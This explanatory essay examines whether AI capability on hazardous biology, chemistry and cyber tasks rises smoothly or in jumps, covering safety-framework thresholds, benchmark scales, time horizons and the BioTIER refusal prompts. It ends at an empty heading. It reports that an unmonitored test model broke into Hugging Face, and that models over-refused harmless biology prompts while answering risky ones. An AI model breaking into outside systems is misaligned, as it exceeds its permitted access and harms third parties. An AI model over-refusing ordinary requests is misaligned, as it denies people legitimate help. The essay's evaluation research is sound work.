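# Does AI capability on hazardous tasks rise smoothly or in jumps, and what that means for risk thresholds

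## What capability thresholds are and why the shape of progress matters

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which an AI developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. Developers of the most advanced AI models use thresholds to manage the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a destructive cyberattack. Before releasing a new model, a developer tests it on tasks related to the danger, compares the results with the threshold, and decides which protections the model needs.

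METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea of such safety policies in 2023. Its overview *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one.

A developer can only test the models it has, and the next one will probably be stronger. If ability on dangerous tasks rises steadily from model to model, results from current models give some warning of what later ones will be able to do. If ability can jump, a model may pass from harmless to dangerous between two rounds of testing, before anyone has built the safeguards. People who work on thresholds disagree about which to expect, and they often mean different things by "jump".

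### Hazardous-knowledge tasks and how evaluators test them

A hazardous-knowledge task tests knowledge or skill that could help someone cause mass harm, mainly in biology, chemistry or cyber operations. Most such tasks also have an ordinary use. For example, vaccine researchers routinely work out why laboratory experiments failed, and the same skill would help someone who intends harm. Evaluators test for this kind of knowledge and skill in four main ways.

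The simplest kind of test is a question set, a fixed list of difficult questions with known answers. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risk, ran several of these on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its public release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the baseline for human experts is 21.6%. SecureBio left out the questions that the model refused to answer, to measure what the model can do and not what an ordinary user can get out of it. Question sets are easy to repeat on every new model, so they are good for tracking trends, but they don't measure whether a model can complete a whole project.

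In agent tasks, the model gets tools and a goal and has to carry out a long series of steps by itself. One of SecureBio's tasks is to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, at times beating the published results. OpenAI also reports a test by Sequitur Research that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can manage alone, using harmless stand-in organisms, as Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The equivalent tests for cyber operations use practice networks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) draw on results from a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, and they warn that success there does not directly estimate success against real targets.

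In expert red teaming, specialists act as attackers and question the model freely. SecureBio's virologists did this with GPT-6.2 Astra, checking both what it knew and whether it would answer. A specialist can follow up on a half-right answer and notice help that no fixed question would have brought out. But the result is the judgement of a few people and is hard to compare between models.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with other tools, such as the internet alone. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one the model and the other only the internet, and compare how they do. If 12 out of 100 people finish the task with the internet and 18 out of 100 finish it with the model, the uplift is six percentage points, or 50% more successes. These trials give the most direct evidence about whether a model would help an attacker,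 but recruiting and training people takes time, and the trials so far are hard to compare. They differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which threats they cover, how they score the work and how big a difference they think matters.

### From a test result to a safeguard

A threshold turns such results into a rule that if a model has a stated ability, certain safeguards must be in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes a good rule as a pair of measurements, with one standing in for the level of risk, such as a score on agent tasks, and the other for the strength of the safeguards. When the risk measure reaches a set level, the safeguard measure must reach its own set level, and a developer that cannot meet this requirement should pause. OpenAI applied a rule of this form in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly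 capable in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards (*ChatGPT agent System Card*).

The weak part of the rule is the evidence that its condition has been met. No developer can ask a group of novices to build a real weapon and count the successes, so every judgement is an inference from safer or smaller tasks. The inference is strongest when a model does badly, because a model that cannot answer test questions about the work is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through it. Once a model outscores experts, the same questions can no longer show that it is safe, but they don't show that it is dangerous either. The developer can then say only that it cannot rule out the dangerous ability, and whether that is enough to trigger safeguards is a policy decision.

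Developers keep considerable discretion over how they define and apply these thresholds. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' policies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

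### The wording now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now at version 2, has two levels. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It still used both levels that November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, according to a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

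Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, has separate misuse levels for cyber operations and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first cyber uplift level, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce from version 3.0 (September 2025), shows how the company frames a threshold.

| Level | Ability that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and to use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | At least the protections Anthropic calls ASL-3: filters on dangerous exchanges, access controls, constant attempts to break the safeguards, and security controls |
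| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses |
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
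| OpenAI, Critical (biology and chemistry) | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole technical cycle without human intervention once it has the equipment | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Security and deployment mitigations |

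The levels differ in whose ability they concern. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of a person with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For novel weapons, OpenAI refers simply to an expert, while Anthropic describes a well-funded team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, that would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred top specialists. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to fit "the threat model of concern" more closely.

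They also differ in what they measure uplift against. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with nothing better than the best AI models of 2023. For cyber, Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI. Internet search now includes AI-written answers, so a trial's control group with today's internet may already get some of the help that OpenAI's baseline would count as uplift. The difference between the groups would then understate the uplift over 2021 tools.

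The wording doesn't specify what share of novices a model must enable to reach OpenAI's High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that it could be one novice in 10,000 or all of them. Companies also define cyber thresholds differently, and Anthropic has none. Anterola and colleagues observe that OpenAI's cyber levels depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would result, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

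California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, sets a lower bar for harm than OpenAI does. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI uses "severe harm" to mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and addresses the statutory definition in a separate document.

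### Steady progress or jumps

On one view, AI capability rises steadily, so test scores approach the threshold gradually and the developer has time to prepare safeguards. SecureBio's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra fit this view. The model scored about three percentage points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the virology test, did modestly better on another question set, and did worse on two more. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in biological capabilities. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to its rules. These levels trigger an assessment before a model reaches one of the main thresholds. This approach makes most sense if progress is gradual, because an early warning helps only if models spend some time between the two levels.

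Still, two neighbouring models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule. Both were already far above the expert baseline, and small differences at that level show little about how fast earlier models approached it.

On the other view, ability or its consequences can jump. Stelling and colleagues hold that AI capabilities may improve rapidly and unpredictably, possibly before adequate safeguards exist. They conclude that thresholds need a safety margin, a gap between the level that triggers safeguards and the level that is dangerous. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 seem to support this view. After rating its earlier models no higher than High for cyber operations, the company announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new one. Another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Constantin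 (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that people should expect the unexpected from AI.

This is good evidence that a capable developer can misjudge its own model and so lack a safeguard when it is needed, but weaker evidence that the model's ability jumped. Even when progress is smooth, a forecaster can be badly wrong about where a model is on the curve. And a steadily improving model will eventually cross the line from High to Critical, so its label will change suddenly even if its ability has barely changed.

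### Four separate questions

The dispute runs together four questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

Raising a test score from 60% to 70% may not take the same improvement in ability as raising it from 20% to 30%. Suppose a test consists of 50 tasks that are all about equally hard. A model that improves at a constant pace will fail nearly all of them for a long time and then, within a short period, pass nearly all of them. The sudden rise in the score comes from the choice of tasks. Researchers can partly correct for this with a curve that relates the chance of success to the gap between ability and difficulty, if they have a sound way of measuring difficulty.

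Even if capability could be measured perfectly, it might not rise evenly from one model to the next. A new training method or much more computing power could bring more progress in one generation than in the previous three. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Only data from many models can show whether such advances appear as breaks in the trend or blend into a trend already made up of many small advances.

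Harm doesn't necessarily rise evenly with ability either. Someone who is nine-tenths of the way through a weapons project has no weapon, so a model's ability could rise for years with little effect and then help someone complete the last step. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm from each success. A model that doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success therefore quadruples expected harm. Expected harm can also change while ability stays the same. When a developer releases a model's weight files, anyone can copy and modify them, so more people can use the same ability with fewer restraints.

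The timing of the tests also matters. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its public release. Suppose that 60 on a 100-point scale is dangerous, and that a developer triggers safeguards at 50 and tests every three months. If ability rises by two points a month, it rises six points between tests, so at least one test will fall inside the ten-point margin. If it rises just as steadily by five points a month, it rises 15 points between tests, and a model can score 49 in one round and 64 in the next. If the testing dates are unrelated to the model's progress, the model will skip the whole margin between tests one time in three.

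## What task difficulty means and whether it forms an even scale

Whether equal steps in a test score reflect equal steps in ability depends on how hard the tasks are. A safety margin means little on a scale whose units vary in size. Researchers measure task difficulty in several ways, which don't always agree.

### Three measures of difficulty

The most widely used measure of a task's difficulty is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that about four people typically try each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human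 time and used an expert's figure instead. METR thinks its times are probably longer than someone who already knows the project would need, because its contractors start without that background.

Evaluators can also measure difficulty by the share of people who succeed. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are very hard by this measure, since even experts get most of them wrong, although each is a single question rather than a project. A low share may mean that a task needs rare knowledge, in which case extra time would help most people very little.

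Difficulty can be inferred from models' results, without human volunteers, by counting a task as hard if only the strongest models pass it. But Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, warn that this estimate can reflect things other than difficulty. A faulty task that nobody could complete will look extremely hard, and a task that appeared in the models' training data will look easy.

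OSWorld, a set of simple tasks on an ordinary computer, shows how far these measures can diverge. The tasks are very easy by human time, with a median of about 112 seconds, but look less easy by human success rate, which is only about 73%. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that they were hard for the AI systems of 2025, the best of which scored a little over 40%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that, at about that time, the best models had even odds of completing software tasks that take people around 100 minutes. The two-minute tasks were therefore harder for AI than software tasks some fifty times as long. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which few people would consider a difficulty.

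METR partly reconciles the two human measures by dividing the time by the success rate, so a 112-second task with 73% success counts as about 155 seconds. This doesn't reduce the gap between what is hard for people and what is hard for models, which also appears in work that involves no clicking. *RIDE* (2025) inferred the difficulty of mathematics problems from the answers of 35 models and compared it with human ratings. The rank correlation was only 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable relation between how much human markers disagreed on a short-answer question and how badly language models marked pupils' answers to it.

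### The success curve

Researchers borrow item response theory from educational testing to turn results into a scale. It estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from a table of which test-takers got which questions right.

Probability is an awkward measure of ability because it stops at 0 and 1, while ability can keep growing. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), have no upper limit. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 90% chance means odds of 9. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds gives the logit, which has no lower limit either. The logit is 0 at a 50% chance, about 1 at 73%, 2 at 88% and 3 at 95%. It is negative below 50%, so a 27% chance is about −1.

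The theory then assumes that the logit rises in a straight line with the gap between ability and difficulty:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(C − D)

Exponentiating both sides gives P/(1 − P) = exp(a(C − D)). Solving for P gives the success curve:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here P is the model's chance of success. C is its latent capability, a single number that stands for general ability. D is the task's difficulty, inferred from models' results and expressed on the same scale as C. When C equals D, P is 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly P changes as the gap between C and D grows. If a model's capability is one unit above the task's difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time with a slope of 1 and 98% of the time with a slope of 4.

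Under this curve, equal gains in score take unequal gains in ability. Moving from 60% to 70% takes 0.44 logits, moving from 20% to 30% takes 0.54, and moving from 98% to 99% takes 0.70. So one percentage point near the top of a test can take a larger gain in ability than ten points in the middle.

Researchers can apply the curve to a single task or to a whole benchmark. For a benchmark, P is the average score, and the slope is steeper when the tasks are more similar in difficulty.

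The method can also compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose that all slopes are 1 and that model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. A's ability is then one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are two units apart. If model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, it is one unit above A, and the curve predicts that it would score 88% on the easy one.

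### What the results cannot determine

Capability and difficulty enter the curve only through the gap C − D. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps and the predicted scores unchanged, so the data can't determine where zero lies. Halving every C and D while doubling every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data can't determine the size of the unit either.

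Researchers choose the scale's zero and unit by convention. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The research organisation Epoch AI, where several of them work, uses the same method with different units for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts GPT-5 at 150, as Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. Because the zero is a convention, percentage differences between scores don't measure how much more capable one model is than another. GPT-5's original score is 66% higher than GPT-4's, but moving the zero up by one unit would change the scores to 1.65 and 0.60, a difference of 175%.

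These changes don't affect the ratio between two gaps. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, which is 0.49 units above GPT-4 and 0.56 below GPT-5, so the later step is about 14% larger whatever the zero and unit. A scale with this property, such as temperature in Celsius, is called an interval scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like the finishing places in a race, where the winner may have been ahead by a second or an hour.

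Whether latent capability really forms an interval scale depends on the shape of the success curve, which is an assumption. To see why, replace every capability with K = exp(C) and every difficulty with H = exp(D). The success curve becomes

P = 1/(1 + (H/K)^a)

This version predicts the same score for every model on every test, so no test result could be evidence for one version over the other. But the two versions space the models differently. Three models at C = 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced on the original scale, while on the new one they are at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the upper gap is nearly three times the lower one.

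One reason to prefer C is that if all tasks have the same slope, an extra unit of C adds the same number of logits on every task, however easy or hard. But this makes the units even in terms of the odds of answering correctly, and someone judging danger may need a different kind of evenness.

### The same progress on three scales

Ho and colleagues fitted their curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it. Even so, the estimated capability of the best models rose in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

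Since a figure such as 2.65 means little by itself, they related it to METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it has an even chance of success. They used about 60% of the models for which METR had published horizons to find a formula, and the rest to check it:

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The match was good, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, the formula gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes, close to the 4 minutes that METR's own data give. A year's progress adds 0.55 to C, which adds 3.69 × 0.55 = 2.03 to the exponent and so multiplies the horizon by exp(2.03), or about 7.6. At that rate the horizon doubles roughly every four months, although the paper's main text gives about five.

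The table shows a model series that starts at GPT-4's level and improves at exactly this rate. The last column shows the models' scores on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.70 and a slope of 4.

| Time | Latent capability | 50% time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 1% |
| After 1 year | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 10% |
| After 2 years | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 50% |
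| After 3 years | 3.25 | 28 hours | 90% |

Every column shows the same progress. Latent capability rises by the same amount each year, the time horizon grows much faster each year, and the benchmark score barely moves in the first year, then climbs 40 points in each of the next two. Calling this progress "linear" or "exponential" therefore has no definite meaning unless the scale is specified.

The choice also affects forecasts. If a forecaster at the end of the second year extends the latest trend by one more year, a straight line in hours gives a horizon of 6.8 hours, while a straight line in latent capability gives 28 hours. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that exponential growth in the horizon fitted far better than a straight line in hours. This is a practical reason to forecast with latent capability or the logarithm of the horizon,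 even if neither has a natural unit.

Small errors on one scale can also become large ones on another. The formula converts the confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year into horizon growth of 5.3-fold to 11.8-fold a year. After three years, the total growth could be between about 150-fold and about 1,700-fold, even if the formula is exactly right.

Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks in the index, because few models had done well on them yet and most results came from the flat bottom of the curve. A single capability score also doesn't show whether a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

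### Human time as a measuring stick

METR's method uses the same success curve, but it replaces inferred difficulty with the logarithm of human time. In the original study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The logit of success falls by a fixed amount each time the task doubles in length:

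ln(P/(1 − P)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. On METR's tasks β averages roughly 0.6, so each doubling in length divides the odds of success by exp(0.6), or about 1.8. An 80% chance of success is 1.39 logits, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is 2.3 doublings. The 80% horizon should therefore be about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, as Kwa and colleagues found. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

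The horizon measures the length of task, in human time, that a model completes about half the time, not how long the model can work. That rate is an average, and a model's chance on each task may be far from even. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes people therefore doesn't capture much of what makes it hard for a model.

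The estimates can also rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 were advancing through the one-to-four-hour range, where METR had only 14 tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

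Human time makes an even scale to the extent that it tracks the difficulty inferred from models. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) inferred difficulty by fitting a success curve to models' results on several benchmarks, without using human completion times. They then compared the inferred difficulties with METR's human times for 170 tasks. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. Using this relation, they estimated that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months.

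This supports the time-horizon approach, because the fit could easily have shown no such pattern. But the match depends on METR's tasks, so it doesn't show that human time would track difficulty equally well in another field. The fit also shows how arbitrary the units are. One unit on the scale of Liu and colleagues multiplies human time by 2.26, while one unit on the scale of Ho and colleagues multiplies the horizon by 40.

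Nguyen and Fithian found that the relation between human time and inferred difficulty isn't a straight line everywhere, even on METR's own tasks. They reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and let the line bend to fit the data. It was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all twelve measures they used.

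The two findings are compatible. METR's tasks range from about a second to many hours, or some 16 doublings, and the flat stretch covers only about four of them. A straight line can fit the whole range well and still be wrong in one part of it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and they confirm that human time predicts AI success well overall. When they estimated ability directly and rescaled it, the result was almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's numbers may therefore measure ability well but be slightly off when read as minutes.

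Nobody knows whether the relation between task length and difficulty stays straight for tasks longer than those METR has tested. If it flattens again beyond a day, models could go from one-day to one-week tasks with little improvement in underlying ability, and their time horizon would seem to jump.

### Is any of these scales the right one?

Lewis argues, more radically, that AI capability has no good scale. The logistic curve is a convention, and other curves can fit benchmark results about as well while spacing the models differently. The method also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the results show only how the models rank.

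Lewis also suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may have more to do with people than with AI, because the time a person needs for a task seems to rise exponentially as the task gets harder for them. If so, models that improve in even steps of difficulty will show exponential growth in time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Few people would accept this, which is a good reason not to treat minutes of horizon as units of capability.

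The tests also change along with the models. The Epoch index and METR's horizons both show faster progress from 2024, but they may not independently confirm each other. Many new reasoning tests appeared at about the same time as new reasoning models, and these tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the older tests did. Lewis thinks this could have produced some or all of the acceleration, but says the evidence is far from conclusive.

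These objections matter less for a threshold that names a concrete ability, which doesn't need an even scale. If two scales make the same predictions, as C and K do, choosing between them can't change the estimated chance that a model will complete a given task. Such a threshold also fits the advice in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* to track specific milestones instead of combining everything into one number. The objections matter more for a safety margin, because setting one at ten points or half a unit assumes that the distance means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

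It may be possible to build a difficulty scale that doesn't depend on who takes the test. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses puzzles in which the solver must find the rule behind a sequence. A puzzle's difficulty is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply it. Each extra bit doubles the expected effort of finding the answer, so the scale has a true zero and a meaningful unit. Across twelve language models, harder puzzles had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The method can also rate a puzzle nobody has solved yet. But it needs someone who already knows the rule, and few real projects can be set out as puzzles with a known rule. It also relies on a particular language model to count the bits.

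Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, also question whether a single scale is appropriate. They argue that every test score presupposes a theory of what capability is, and that evaluators rarely state theirs. One alternative to the success curve treats ability as a checklist of skills, with each task requiring several of them. On this view, a model that lacks one essential skill will fail the task however strong its other skills are, and a single capability number would overestimate its chances. Hazardous-knowledge tasks may work this way, which is one reason to sort them by the skills they need.

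### From software to cyber operations and biology

Most of the evidence so far comes from software, mathematics and general knowledge. In 2025, METR tried to extend the method to other fields, using nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were all between roughly 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, while one that doubles every 20 months grows only 2.3-fold, so applying one field's growth rate to another could be a serious mistake.

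In some fields, time was a poor measure of difficulty. The length of a video, for example, hardly predicted how hard a question about it was. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and still answered 67% correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that this is because a longer video doesn't require more steps of work. Time is a useful measure of difficulty only if longer tasks contain more steps where a model can fail.

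Cyber operations resemble software closely enough for the method to work, and several groups have applied it. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found that the horizon doubled about every five months and that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated that two leading models of early 2026 had a horizon of about three hours.

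The growth rates agree, but the horizons differ widely. Going from six minutes to three hours is a 30-fold increase, which would take more than two years at Lyptus's rate, yet only months separate the two sets of models. Much of the difference probably comes from how human time was measured. For many of the tasks, Peters used the fastest team's time in a competition, and agrees that this could have made the horizons much shorter. If every human time is too short by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected, but the horizon is wrong, and a threshold expressed in hours would have the same error.

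Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter standard of 80% success. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded the trend. They were also nearing the limit of what the test could measure. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time while GPT-5.5 solved five, even though AISI limited how much text each model could process. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

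Even within one attack, a model's measured progress can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted in steps or in expert hours. In the best run of an early 2026 study on AISI's 32-step simulated corporate network, a model completed 22 steps, or 69%. AISI reported that those steps would have taken an expert about 6 of the estimated 14 hours, or 43%. The remaining steps were longer on average, so counting steps made the model look closer to finishing than counting hours did.

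No comparable series of time horizons appears to exist for biology. *BixBench3* (2026) describes existing biology benchmarks as relatively short, mostly questions or isolated pieces of analysis. *OmicsBench* (2026) adds that such tests can't show whether an AI agent carries its results from one stage of a study to the next. Both try to fill this gap with longer tasks, but in computational biology rather than laboratory work. In biosecurity, the closest equivalent to METR's human data is from *ABC-Bench* (2026), which collected 175 hours of work by human experts on practical molecular biology tasks. AI agents matched or exceeded the experts on these tasks, but researchers would need many more tasks, with lengths spread evenly from minutes to days, to calculate a time horizon.

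Even with more data, human time might be a poor guide to difficulty in laboratory work. An experiment may take three days because something has to grow, which makes it longer but not harder. A manual step may take only two minutes, yet most beginners may fail at it because it depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and seldom write down. Counting only hands-on time would exclude the waiting but would still understate the difficulty of short steps that require skill.

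The pace of progress may differ too. Developers have made their fastest gains where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and training works less well where success is slow to confirm. In METR's November update, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Many biological results are slow to confirm, which gives some reason to expect slower progress in laboratory work than in software. The case for a difference is weaker for written biology questions, since METR found that progress on science questions kept pace with progress on programming.

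Difficulty is hardest to measure for the tasks that risk thresholds are meant to address. A success curve can place a task on the scale only after models have attempted it and some have succeeded. Predicting difficulty from a written description works poorly. Across 17 benchmarks, Krsteski and Meyer's best method achieved a rank correlation of only 0.23 on benchmarks it hadn't seen. Since nobody can run a real weapons project as a test, experts have to judge its value of D, however precisely researchers measure C.

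## Sorting hazardous tasks by the kind of skill they need

Equally hard tasks can require very different skills. A model that can recall any published fact may be no help to someone who can't keep cells alive in a dish. People who assess misuse risk therefore sort hazardous tasks by whether the threat is known or novel, whether the knowledge is published or tacit, and whether the work happens at a computer or at a laboratory bench. They also have to judge how much harm a task could contribute to, separately from its difficulty.

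### Hazard and difficulty

The success curve includes a term for a task's difficulty but not for its hazard. The answers to many of the hardest questions in biology would be useless to an attacker, while a short, easy answer could remove a real obstacle.

BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts from SecureBio, separates the two properties. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts and sorted them into three risk tiers (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). The prompts test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones.

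| Tier | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics | No general user |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Legitimate research with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, and general or widely known information about risky subjects | Everyone |

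Each BioTIER prompt has a tier that reflects how much harm misuse could do and how much scientists need the information. A separate label rates the apparent skill of the person asking as low, medium or high. A prompt in the top tier can therefore come from an apparent beginner, and the harmless tier includes detailed technical questions about routine laboratory methods. Tier and apparent skill are still somewhat related, since the harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual. This is mostly because BioTIER includes simple questions about alarming subjects to test whether models can tell them apart from dangerous requests.

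A total score doesn't show whether a model has improved on the hazardous questions in a test, which matters to anyone who uses the score to judge risk. Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions in a test are highly hazardous, and that a new model scores 70 where the previous one scored 60. The ten extra correct answers could all be on hazardous questions, or all on the other 80.

The tiers also blur into each other. Marshall and colleagues call the boundary of dangerous knowledge a gradient, and the 52 models they tested handled it badly, both refusing harmless prompts and answering risky ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the two riskier tiers, more than any other model, but it also refused almost a quarter of those in the harmless tier, mainly ones close to the boundary. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the riskier prompts. Most of the models answered every prompt on one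 top-tier theme, which the team doesn't name for safety reasons.

A refusal score such as BioTIER measures how often a model answers requests. BioTIER's graders checked whether a reply contained the substance of what the user had asked for, but not whether it was correct. The score can also change even if the model's knowledge of biology doesn't. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless tier on October 29, 2026 and 56.7% a week later, because of changes to the safeguards around the model. BioTIER scores therefore can't place a model on a scale of ability.

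### Known and novel threats

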